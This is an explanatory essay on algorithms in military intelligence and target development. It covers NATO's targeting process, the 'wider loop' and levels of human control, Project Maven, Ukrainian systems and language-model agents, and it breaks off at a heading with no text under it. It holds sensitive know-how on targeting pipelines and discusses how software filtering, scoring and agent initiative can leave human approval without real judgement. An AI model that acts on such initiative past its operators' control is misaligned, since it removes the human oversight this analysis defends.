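# Algorithms in Military Intelligence and Target Development, and What They Leave to Human Judgement

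## What is the wider loop?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, matching a weapon or other means to it, carrying out the attack and checking what it did. Much of that work happens in offices, often months before anyone releases a weapon. Intelligence analysts study an enemy, staff officers draw up target lists, lawyers review them and a commander approves them. Software has long helped with parts of this work, and militaries are now handing more of it to artificial intelligence (AI).

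Public debate about AI in war has mostly been about autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on. Most governments that have spoken on the subject agree that people should keep some control over such weapons. The usual phrase is "meaningful human control", which means, roughly, that people understand and direct a use of force well enough to answer for it. Governments disagree about what the phrase requires, and about whether people must control the weapon, each attack, or the whole process that leads up to an attack. The "wider loop" is a name for that whole process.

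The term comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a joint report by two Dutch advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the CAVV, a committee of lawyers that advises on public international law. Two ministers had asked them that year for advice on autonomous weapons. At the time, most writers sorted weapons by where the human stood in relation to a "loop", meaning the decision to select and attack a target. With a human in the loop, a person picks the target and the weapon goes to it, as with a cruise missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks the target and a person can step in, as with the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. With a human out of the loop, the weapon picks the target and nobody can stop it. The report's example was the Israeli Harpy, an uncrewed aircraft that flies a search pattern and attacks any radar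 that fits its criteria.

The councils thought people were using the word "loop" for two things. The narrow loop is the last steps of an attack, which select and engage a specific target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process around those steps, from objectives and intelligence to planning and later assessment. A person can be absent from the narrow loop and still decide a great deal in the wider one. The councils borrowed the phrase "beyond the wider loop" for the case where people have no part even in the wider loop, and a machine itself sets the military objective and the time and place of the attack. They doubted that any state would want such a weapon, and did not expect one for several decades.

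### The six steps

The AIV and CAVV based their description of the wider loop on NATO's six-step targeting process. They warned that the process is less orderly in practice, since staffs often go back and forth between steps. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes who does what at each step. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, sat in on military courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners.

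Political decisions come before the six steps. The North Atlantic Council, where every NATO member has a representative, decides to intervene and sets the aims, restrictions and approved target categories, such as air defences or military supplies. This guidance is often vague. In step one, "end state and commander's objectives", the joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns the guidance into military objectives and then into tasks.

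Step two is "target development and prioritisation". Staffs turn the broad categories into particular places, objects and people, and the commander approves a ranked list of them. In step three, "capabilities analysis", specialists match each target with a means of attack, which may be a bomb or something non-lethal such as electronic warfare. They also estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The commander has to weigh that estimate against the military gain.

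In step four, "commander's decision and force assignment", the commander gives final approval and assigns each target to the air, land, sea or special forces. In step five, "mission planning and force execution", the unit that receives the target does its own detailed planning and carries out the attack. The narrow loop is part of this step, the first in which anything is launched, fired or dropped.

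In step six, "assessment", staffs work out what the attack achieved and whether it was lawful, and their findings feed back into step one. This can be difficult because harm to civilians is not always visible from the air, and establishing it may take people on the ground.

### How something becomes a target

Target development, in step two, turns intelligence about a person, place or object into a documented and checked proposal for attack. Analysts start by looking for targets. They study an enemy system as a whole, such as an air-defence network, to learn which parts depend on which and where damage would matter most. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery. A strike on the wrong point could start a large fire, endanger people nearby and wreck the plant beyond repair, so the planners need a refinery expert as well as a targeting expert. Such a study can take many months.

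Analysts then identify and document each entry. The 2021 edition of *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, requires them to record the entry's identity, location, function and significance, along with a description. They then do more detailed work to add the minimum intelligence that a planner needs for an attack. The entry stays on a "candidate target list" until someone validates it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff have similar standards, which include a fixed structure for each target's electronic folder and a sample checklist.

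Two checks follow. The first, vetting, is about whether the intelligence is correct and whether the building really serves the enemy in the way recorded in the folder. The second, validation, is about whether an attack would be right. Staffs consider whether it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, what might happen to civilians, and what would follow from leaving the target alone.

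The air, land, sea or special forces can then nominate the target, which means proposing it for the joint list. Working groups review it, and a board of military, legal and political advisers presents it to the commander, who approves it, rejects it, or suspends it if there is not enough intelligence. Staffs also keep other lists, including a no-strike list for places such as hospitals and embassies. NATO warns that calling something a "target" does not make attacking it lawful, and requires a legal assessment before any engagement, even when the target has been approved.

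A specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting. She repeats this rough figure without vouching for it. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) notes a bold-type warning in the Pentagon's own manual that careless target development can cause strategic damage to the United States and its allies. In the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State, NATO members overestimated how many targets they could prepare and ran out within days or weeks.

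These steps describe deliberate targeting, in which staffs know of a target early enough to develop it and schedule an attack. Dynamic targeting handles targets identified too late for that, either because nobody expected them or because staffs knew they existed but had not found them in time. The steps are largely the same but must be completed much faster. A pilot on a dynamic mission may take off knowing only which area to patrol and when. The remaining information comes over the radio in as few words as possible, and the pilot may never learn what type of target it is.

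### Control through earlier decisions

The AIV and CAVV used the wider loop to answer the worry that humans lose control of autonomous weapons. They define such a weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching preset criteria, in an attack that nobody can call off once it has begun. The councils argued that the decision to use force comes earlier, when a commander decides to deploy and activate the weapon. By then people have settled what type of target it may attack, how long it may operate and over what area. In the councils' view, the weapon makes no decisions itself and only carries out human rules in response to signals from its sensors.

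How much control this gives depends on how tight the limits are. Article 36, a British campaign group whose analysis the councils used, argues that control weakens and the risk to civilians grows when a weapon runs for longer, covers more ground, has a looser target description, or operates among more people and objects that might fit that description. A weapon that looks for vehicles by their heat and shape could hit a school bus if a commander sends it into a town. So the commander has to know how often the sensors misread things, whether the criteria leave room for false targets, and who else is in the area. The councils ruled out control in name only, so somebody who presses a button when it lights up, with no other information, does not exercise meaningful control.

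Ekelhof came to a similar view by looking at ordinary operations with a human in the cockpit. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, she follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a night of heavy rain and thick cloud. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommended weapon. The bombs are guided by GPS. The pilot flies within range and presses the release when the aircraft's computer suggests the moment, probably without ever seeing the target. Other people, not the pilot, gathered the intelligence about the compound and analysed the law days or weeks before.

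Ekelhof thinks we should ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions, rather than whether this pilot has meaningful control over the weapon, which could be argued either way. Control in a modern military is, in her word, "distributed" among the people who set objectives, develop and approve targets, estimate harm and impose restrictions. Judging whether the organisation has control therefore requires studying how militaries carry out targeting in practice. In her longer article, Ekelhof also concludes that software with no weapon attached can matter as much as an autonomous weapon, perhaps more. A program that selects which data an analyst sees, or puts the label "hostile intent" on what a camera has recorded, affects which targets reach the approved list. Debates about autonomous weapons tend to leave out such programs because a human still makes the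 final decision.

### The objection, and the five levels

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that control at the planning stage is not enough, and they call the Dutch approach "overly permissive". They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. They grant that the approach has some use in deliberate targeting, where planners know that a target exists and where it is. They find it "largely unhelpful" for dynamic targeting, because the commander launching the weapon can judge only a type of target and not yet a particular one.

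This problem is worse with weapons that loiter, circling for long periods in search of something to attack, because the conditions that justified the launch can change in the meantime. The state still owes care to any civilians nearby, but none of its people can now influence what happens. The ICRC made much the same criticism in 2019, when it found that human control in the wider loop does not adequately capture what the law of war requires.

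The objection is a good one against the Dutch position as it stood in 2015. Limits on type, area and duration narrow what can go wrong, but nobody can check the facts about a target that hasn't been found yet. The objection is weaker against Ekelhof's point. For deliberate attacks, Amoroso and Tamburrini would let an autonomous weapon select the target provided that a human approves, and the human has to confirm only that nothing relevant has changed on the battlefield. The F-16 pilot above the clouds could not have confirmed even that by looking. A person at the end of the chain works mainly with what people earlier in the chain have supplied, so requiring judgement at the end cannot make up for its absence earlier.

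Amoroso and Tamburrini did not want one rule for every weapon. They proposed different degrees of control for different missions, places and technologies, and adapted a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey to describe them:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack.
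4. A program selects and attacks, while a human watches and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals set at the planning stage, with no further human part.

Levels one and two would be the normal requirement. States could agree on exceptions, such as level four for systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or a base. Level five would never count as meaningful control.

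The Dutch councils came to accept much of this. In an update prepared in 2021 and published in English as the AIV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), they replaced the loop terms with the five-level scale, arguing that the loop terms had not helped international efforts to clarify concepts and rules. They wrote that level five is incompatible with the law of war and urged the government to seek an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, which they had not done in 2015. But they kept the idea behind the wider loop and still wanted human control at every stage from design and purchase to use.

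The scale has its own problems. The councils now class the Harpy as semi-autonomous, but their 2015 description of it, as a weapon that picks its own radar targets within preset limits and that nobody can stop, reads very much like level five. They also changed Amoroso and Tamburrini's "a program" that suggests or selects targets to "a weapon system", which, read literally, excludes a program that only draws up lists. With either wording, the scale grades the final exchange between human and machine, not how the options on a level-two list were chosen.

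### Weapons and decision support

A program that only draws up lists is a decision support system, meaning software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to people who formally make the decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compare such systems with autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. The first difference they find is where each operates. An autonomous weapon works only in the execution of a mission, the narrow loop. Militaries can use decision support almost anywhere in the wider loop, to nominate, rank and track targets, compare courses of action and assess damage afterwards. Blanchard and Bruun judge that its use in setting a campaign's overall goals is still mostly an aspiration.

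An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack that civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is therefore the safeguard, which works only if they can challenge the output. In practice, the distinction between the two kinds of system is not always clear. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which it fires without waiting for the operator.

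The case for tolerating autonomy in the narrow loop was that people had already made the judgements in the wider one. They had studied the enemy, vetted the intelligence, validated the target and set the limits. The F-16 pilot could bomb through cloud relying on that work. Decision support looks milder than autonomy because a human formally decides, but it can hand some of that earlier work to software. If software had picked out the compound, filled in its folder and estimated how many civilians were near it, the pilot would still have flown the same mission, and the file would have carried the same signatures.

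The Dutch councils used the term "beyond the wider loop" for a machine that runs the entire targeting process by itself. With decision support, by contrast, analysts, lawyers and commanders can all stay in the process and approve what reaches them, while less and less of it is their own judgement. Ekelhof does not think this is bound to happen, and expects that good software could even strengthen control by giving people a better understanding of the situation. She also describes targeting as a chain in which each decision limits the ones after it. If control over a weapon depends on decisions that people made earlier in the chain, a military that automates those decisions removes the basis for that control.

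## Which steps do algorithms now perform, and how?

Suppose a drone films a truck on a road outside a town. Before any commander hears about the truck, someone has to notice it in the video, connect it with other reports, work out what it is doing there and judge whether it belongs on a target list. Software now does some of the work at each step, but how much varies a lot, and militaries have published far more about some steps than others.

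### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave engineers a way to decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. The four stages in their model are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. A designer can automate one stage heavily and leave another to people. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing part of it.

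Researchers in other fields have turned the model into scales. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, uses ten levels for the last two stages. At level 1 a human does everything. At level 4 the machine proposes an option that the human can refuse, at level 6 it carries out its choice unless the human vetoes it within a set time, and at level 10 it decides and acts alone. *Algorithms in the court*, a study of automation in judging, also grades the acquisition of information. At the low end a computer gathers material, displays it and offers filters. Further up it highlights what is relevant, then sets the order in which people see the material, and at the top it filters the data without displaying any of it.

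Unlike Amoroso and Tamburrini's five-level scale for weapons, the four stages can describe a system that waits for human approval before every strike but has already filtered most of what the human will see.

The table breaks the truck example into seven steps. These steps match the stages only roughly, because a program that labels a shape as a truck is already doing some analysis.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What a person used to decide | Stage |
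|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Drone video, satellite and radar images | Boxes with labels | Where to look, and which shapes to report | Acquiring |
| Matching reports | Sightings from separate sensors | One track per vehicle or person | Whether two reports concern the same thing | Analysing |
| Data fusion | Tracks, intercepts, documents, maps | One shared picture | Which source to believe when they conflict | Analysing |
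| Scoring behaviour | Records of movements and contacts | A number for each person or place | What a habit means | Analysing |
| Summarising | Reports, transcripts, detections | A short text | What to pass on and what to leave out | Analysing |
| Ranking nominations | Candidate targets, the commander's priorities | An ordered list | What to examine first | Selecting |
| Proposing a weapon and time | The target's position, nearby forces, fuel | Ranked options | Who attacks, with what, and when | Selecting |

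### Finding the truck

The program that finds trucks in images is a detector, a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers give it images in which people have already drawn a box around each tank or truck, and adjust the values until the program's boxes come close to the human ones. Given a new image, the detector produces boxes, each with a label and a score for how well the pixels fit that label. Someone has to set the minimum score for a box to appear on an analyst's screen. If the minimum is low, the analyst sees more of the trucks but also more tractors mistaken for trucks.

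The boxes in the training images take a great deal of labour. The US programme called Project Maven began with thousands of people labelling and sorting images, according to Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. Ukraine gives its developers a collection of 5 million labelled frames from military missions, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* explains. ("Kill chain" is a military term for the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result.)

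Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that before algorithms took on this work, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days searching drone feeds for small anomalies. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) describes the original idea as software that would scan the feeds and alert analysts when something of interest appeared. There was too much footage for people to watch. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of it by 2019.

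The accuracy of detectors is harder to establish. The Ukrainian ministry reports that its Avengers software identifies 70 percent of enemy equipment in real time, across more than 100,000 video streams a month. It does not report how many of the software's detections are wrong, a figure that matters more to people who could be attacked by mistake. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the military, lists models that "meet or exceed" human performance among Maven's benefits, but the agency is describing its own product. Performance can also vary with conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers on an exercise who noticed a detector getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

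Software can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing who is in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing partly on a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes an example from the 2019 US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Most of the surveillance was pointed at the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

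### Joining the reports

Other sensors are probably watching the road along with the drone. If a radar has also detected the truck, the software has to determine whether the two sensors have detected the same truck or two different ones. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, gives the example of a radar that measures a speed of 45 miles per hour while a camera measures 38.

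To decide whether two speed readings come from the same truck, a system usually checks whether the gap between them is larger than the sensors' normal errors would explain. Suppose the radar is typically off by 3 miles per hour and the camera by 5, and that their errors are unrelated. The typical gap between two readings of the same truck is then the square root of 3² + 5², or about 5.8. A gap of 7 is only 1.2 times that, so the readings could easily come from one truck. If each sensor were typically off by only 1 mile per hour, the same gap would be about five times the typical one, and two trucks would be the better explanation. Real systems compare position, time and heading in the same way. To match people, they may use a phone, a face or a name.

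Davidovic notes that in older systems, programmers had to write and tune matching rules for each pair of sensor types. Where no rule existed, an analyst made the comparison. A wrong match is damaging because it attaches everything recorded about one truck to another. An intercepted call about a weapons delivery could end up in the file of a truck carrying olives.

Data fusion combines the matched reports with everything else. The best public account of this step is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Analysts used to consult many disconnected systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimates that 97 percent of the time went to assembling the data and 3 percent to analysis. By 2024 the Maven software at US Central Command, which covers the Middle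 East, drew on 179 data sources. The commander now sees a single map, on which yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue ones mark places that forces must not strike.

Software that combines sensor readings into one map can hide disagreements between them. Davidovic suspects that conventional fusion software often shows only the reading with the highest confidence, perhaps with a count of how many other sensors agree. Such a count is useful only if the sources are independent. If a drone crew looked at a truck because of an intercepted call, and then described it as "suspected weapons transport", the count would in effect include the call twice.

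Errors also pass from one step to the next. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes these systems as algorithms chained together, each with its own flaws and each feeding the next. For example, if five steps in a row are each right 95 percent of the time, and no error is caught or cancelled out, the final result is right about 77 percent of the time. Later evidence may correct an early mistake, but only if a person or a system compares the two.

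### Scoring, summarising and ranking

Besides identifying and locating the truck, software can score its driver to suggest what role they might play. The best-known public example is Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that processed records from Pakistan's mobile phone network. As Nadibaidze and colleagues describe it, the software analysed people's calls, contacts and travel for patterns that might identify couriers for terrorist groups. It gave everyone a score, high for a suspected courier and low for a civilian. The scores informed drone strikes and other operations, though they were probably only one part of how the United States identified targets.

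A score of this kind measures how closely a person's habits resemble those of known couriers. Someone who travels a lot, changes phones and speaks to many people in different towns may be a courier, a journalist or a trader. An analyst studying that person would have to decide what the habits meant. With a scoring program, developers decide much of this in advance, when they choose the records and the examples of known couriers. The data can come from civilian sources, and *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes a growing military use of such datasets to work out "patterns of life", the daily routines of people in an area.

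Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are now used for some of the written work of intelligence, where they turn reports, transcripts or lists of detections into short texts. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, turning intelligence reports into plain language for officers. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that such models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. Summarising itself involves judgement, because an analyst writing a summary chooses which doubts to keep, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell whether a word like "possibly" was dropped.

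The truck may now be one of many candidate targets. Software can rank them, for instance by how well they fit the commander's priorities or how soon they are likely to move. The ranking matters because staff have limited time and may never get to the lowest-ranked targets. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN, 2026) cites sources familiar with US operations who describe Claude and other tools flagging potential targets in Iran. It also describes a video in which Stanley demonstrates how Maven moves a detection into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Published accounts explain this workflow better than they explain how targets are ranked.

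### Proposing a weapon and a time

Militaries have long used computers to match targets with means of attack. Conventional software can calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same inputs always give the same answer. Newer systems do this for many units at once. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, according to CSIS, a user selects a detected target and Maven lists nearby aircraft or other forces. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and a recommendation algorithm proposes a ranking. The proposed time depends largely on which unit can arrive soonest, at least in the versions officials have shown.

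Ukraine has something similar for artillery, a program called Kropyva that volunteers first built in 2014. A scout enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and the program sends them to the nearest battery. According to one report, 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners use it. The ministry estimates that arranging artillery fire by hand used to take 15 to 20 minutes or longer. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish whether a similar program, GIS Arta, uses AI, and one expert they cite calls such programs "traditional software". So this step can become very fast without machine learning.

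In the systems described here, a person still initiates the last stage, acting. After choosing an aircraft, a Maven user can order the strike from the same screen, and the software transmits the order. The user can then watch the result through drones or other sensors.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven, an American product, combines many of these steps. It began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team under Cukor to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Its first detectors were in use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by that December. Google was an early partner but left after its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

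The name now covers two related things. NGA Maven is a set of models for analysing imagery and video. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which people see the detections alongside other data and act on them, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office runs it. Palantir's documents list six basic functions:

- keeping a shared picture of the battlefield
- managing targets
- planning and carrying out operations
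- detecting objects
- checking which intelligence can go to allies
- generating text with language models

Users see different data and screens according to their role and security clearance. A request passes digitally from the analyst who reviews a detection to the officers who choose targets, then to the unit that fires, and back to analysts who assess the damage. Probasco describes the same chain without Maven as manual, inefficient and open to error at every handover.

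The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed much of the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, revising it every 90 days. Probasco reports that about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions in an hour to choose or dismiss a target, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people divided these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

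These results are impressive, but they concern only speed and staffing. CSIS infers from the way users review the software's labels that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. The exercise figures cannot support that inference because they do not show how many of the chosen targets were correct. Outside exercises, a Central Command official credited Maven with helping to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and said that people had checked its recommendations.

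Adoption has been fast. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, counted 20,000 active users across more than 35 military tools. That was four times the number in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. A year later Stanley told the House subcommittee that the platform had over 50,000 users. He also reported a fourfold increase in users and an eightfold increase in the AI data they consume each day. CSIS had estimated roughly 80,000 users by extending Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, but Stanley's count is the better one to use. Comparing it with Whitworth's does not give a reliable growth rate, because Whitworth was counting users of NGA Maven and Stanley was counting users of the Maven Smart System.

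In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the platform a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Stanley asks how to extend this kind of data-driven warfare to more than three million users across the department.

Anthropic's Claude had supplied the language functions, but in early 2026 the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The Pentagon has made agreements with other companies, and Palantir says its software can work with different models. A new model may give targeting staff a different summary of the same report.

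### Intelligence without human hands

In most of these steps, a person reviews the result before it is passed on. The NGA has begun to skip this review for some products. In June 2025, Whitworth announced that the agency was circulating intelligence labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), with "no human hands" involved in making or sending it. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reported that readers at the highest levels of the US government receive such products.

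Software fills in the label for each product, showing whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. He also said that a human may need to double-check the model's output in some situations, including targeting.

In a fully machine-made product, algorithms carry out two of the four stages, acquiring and analysing, from beginning to end. Labelling the product as machine-made is better than sending it out unmarked, but readers also need to know how often products made that way are wrong. The NGA has started a programme to accredit imagery models against common standards for accuracy, reliability and security. By May 2025 it had accredited two.

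### NATO, Britain and Ukraine

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, lists intelligence fusion, targeting and planning among the system's uses. The command at Brunssum in the Netherlands had the system by March 2026. That month, the deputy commander at Norfolk, Virginia, told Janes (2026) that his headquarters would begin integrating it in April or May.

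In June 2026 the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability, and it is cleared to run on NATO's classified network for both missions and exercises. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) mentions models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, with more to come. It describes only one use in any detail, an exercise in which the system helped write the script and generate the opposing force's responses. These announcements do not report that the system has helped select targets for a real attack.

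Britain is at an earlier stage. According to *Project Maven*, an online encyclopaedia article, the government announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 to develop AI for military decision-making and targeting, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. This does not show what British forces use now. There is even less evidence about China. Stanley's testimony cites an estimate that the Chinese state has put at least $150 billion into energy and computing for AI, but it describes no Chinese targeting software.

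Ukraine, by contrast, has used its systems in war throughout. Avengers runs inside DELTA, the armed forces' digital map of the battlefield, and marks equipment in drone video. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine estimates that this can save analysts up to 90 percent of the time they spend on the imagery. Another system, Griselda, gathers information from satellites, drones, social media and hacked enemy databases. According to a Ukrainian minister, information reaches a recipient 28 seconds after entering the system. Ukraine also uses Palantir's software. Palantir's chief executive, who has an obvious interest in saying so, claims that the software is behind most of the country's targeting. The ministry's stated rule is that a human makes the final decision to attack.

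### How an agent differs from a fixed pipeline

Most of the software described so far is a pipeline in which programmers set the order of the steps in advance. They also set the conditions that trigger an alert, such as an object crossing a line on the map. A step may use machine learning, as a detector does, but this does not change which step comes next.

A language-model agent has no such fixed order. It gets an instruction in ordinary language and makes a plan. It then uses tools, such as a database search or a camera, checks what they return, and repeats this until the result meets the goal. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, illustrates the difference with a commander who says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which one. A pipeline that nobody has programmed to look for hostages cannot answer the question,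 so a person has to go through the video. An agent could search all the sensor data and find that three cameras had picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothes. It could then name the most likely truck, with a probability and its reasons.

The example shows the appeal of this approach and some of its difficulties. The blue might be a tarpaulin, and three cameras filming the same tarpaulin would provide very little more evidence than one. A language model's stated probability may also not be based on any measured error rate.

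Davidovic attributes agents' abilities to four features. The first is initiative. If the evidence is weak, an agent can send another drone without going back to the operator, and it also decides whether and when to ask a human. In a pipeline, programmers decide this in advance, for instance by having the system ask whenever the confidence score falls below a certain value. The second is interpretation, which lets an agent work with material that nobody has sorted or labelled. It might read in a patrol's report that vehicles were gathering near a tree line at dusk, connect this with heat readings from the night before, and flag a threat.

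A goal-oriented agent breaks a broad order into smaller tasks and rearranges them as things change. If ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it might create tasks for surveillance, identifying threats and interception, then reorder them when a new aircraft appears on radar. An agent with dynamic memory can use what it has seen and done before. It might rate a sector as low-threat, then raise the rating because a similar radar pattern came before an ambush last time. It could therefore assess the same truck on the same road differently a week later because its memory has changed, even though the road looks no different to the operator.

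Davidovic argues that, because of these features, human judgement has little effect wherever agents do the fusion. Her argument that agents would fuse data better than older software is plausible, but it is based on how agents are built, not on trials with battlefield data.

### What is in use and what is planned

Militaries use algorithms for detection, fusion and ranking strike options, and language models to summarise reports and answer questions. It is less clear how far they use agents, partly because people use the word for very different things, from assistants that look up a rule to systems that send drones to gather evidence about a truck. Stanley's office has deployed more than 60,000 agents on the Pentagon's general AI platform, but his examples, which search the US legal code or offer guidance on the law of armed conflict, are of the first kind.

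Maven includes Agent Studio, which, according to Palantir's documents, provides interactive assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. The example is evidence that the software can do this, but not that any unit relies on it in combat.

The plans go further. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Stanley says a project with US European Command on "agentic warfighting" is still in development. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, has offered a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Lattice, a battle-management product from the American company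 Anduril, already combines data from many sensors and can recommend sending a drone for a closer look. Davidovic found no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how far any military has got with the kind of agent she describes.

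## How can a human approve a strike without judging it?

To judge a proposed strike, a commander has to weigh the evidence and be able to reach a different answer, whereas approving it only requires saying yes. Commanders normally do both, but software in the wider loop can separate approval from judgement in several ways. Most of these require only fairly simple software, not the language-model agents that Davidovic writes about.

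### What the reviewer never sees

Suppose software has sorted a day's reports about the truck outside the town and shown six of them to the officer who reviews nominations. Four describe visits to a building that the enemy uses. A seventh report, which the software scored too low to show, records that the driver delivers bread there and to most of the street every morning. The officer could read all six carefully and still approve an attack on a truck that was delivering bread.

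Commanders have always relied on other people to select the information they see, but an officer can ask a human analyst what they left out and why. When software does the filtering, the officer can find out what was left out only if the developers kept a record of the discarded reports and gave reviewers a way to search it. Developers tend to present the filtering as a benefit. In a passage that Davidovic quotes, Anduril describes its Lattice product as "intelligently and automatically classifying, evaluating, and prioritizing data" so that the right people get the right data.

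The same thing can happen with recommendations. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, warns that a commander may receive a short list of targets or courses of action without learning how many others there were or how the software ranked them. The commander is then free to choose, but only among options that no one on the staff selected.

### Labels, scores and screens

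What reaches the screen usually comes with a label, a score and a place in a list. An analyst who sees an unmarked image of a truck may start by wondering what it is doing there, but if the same image is marked "suspected weapons transport, 87 percent", the analyst starts by thinking about weapons. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026) of Hamburg University of Technology argues that when people see the machine's recommendation first, it is likely to influence all their later thinking.

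The design of the screen can have a similar effect. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) imagines a system that shows officers how likely an object is to be a lawful target. During testing, the officers keep distrusting correct answers when the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. When the developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, the officers accept the correct answers more often.

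Testing has made the officers and the system together more accurate, as it should. But the developers have also adjusted the display until the officers agree with the machine, so their agreement is now weaker evidence that they have judged anything. The example is invented, and good developers should remove distractions, but a display adjusted this way might one day fail to show a real school bus beside the target.

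### Too little time to doubt

Air-defence crews, who shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft, often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise fire. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, finds that automation has made the crews' role smaller and more difficult. They may have nothing useful to do for long periods and lose track of the situation. Then they must act quickly on the output of a system they may not fully understand. Bode counts these problems among the factors in several disasters, including the shooting down of civilian airliners.

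Much of the hurry in target development comes from the organisation itself, because a warehouse, unlike an incoming missile, will usually still be there tomorrow. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, worries in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that human judgement could become a procedure people complete without much reflection when militaries measure success by the speed and scale of targeting.

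She notes that US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams can work at once and staffs may have prepared some targets long before.

### Checking against the same evidence

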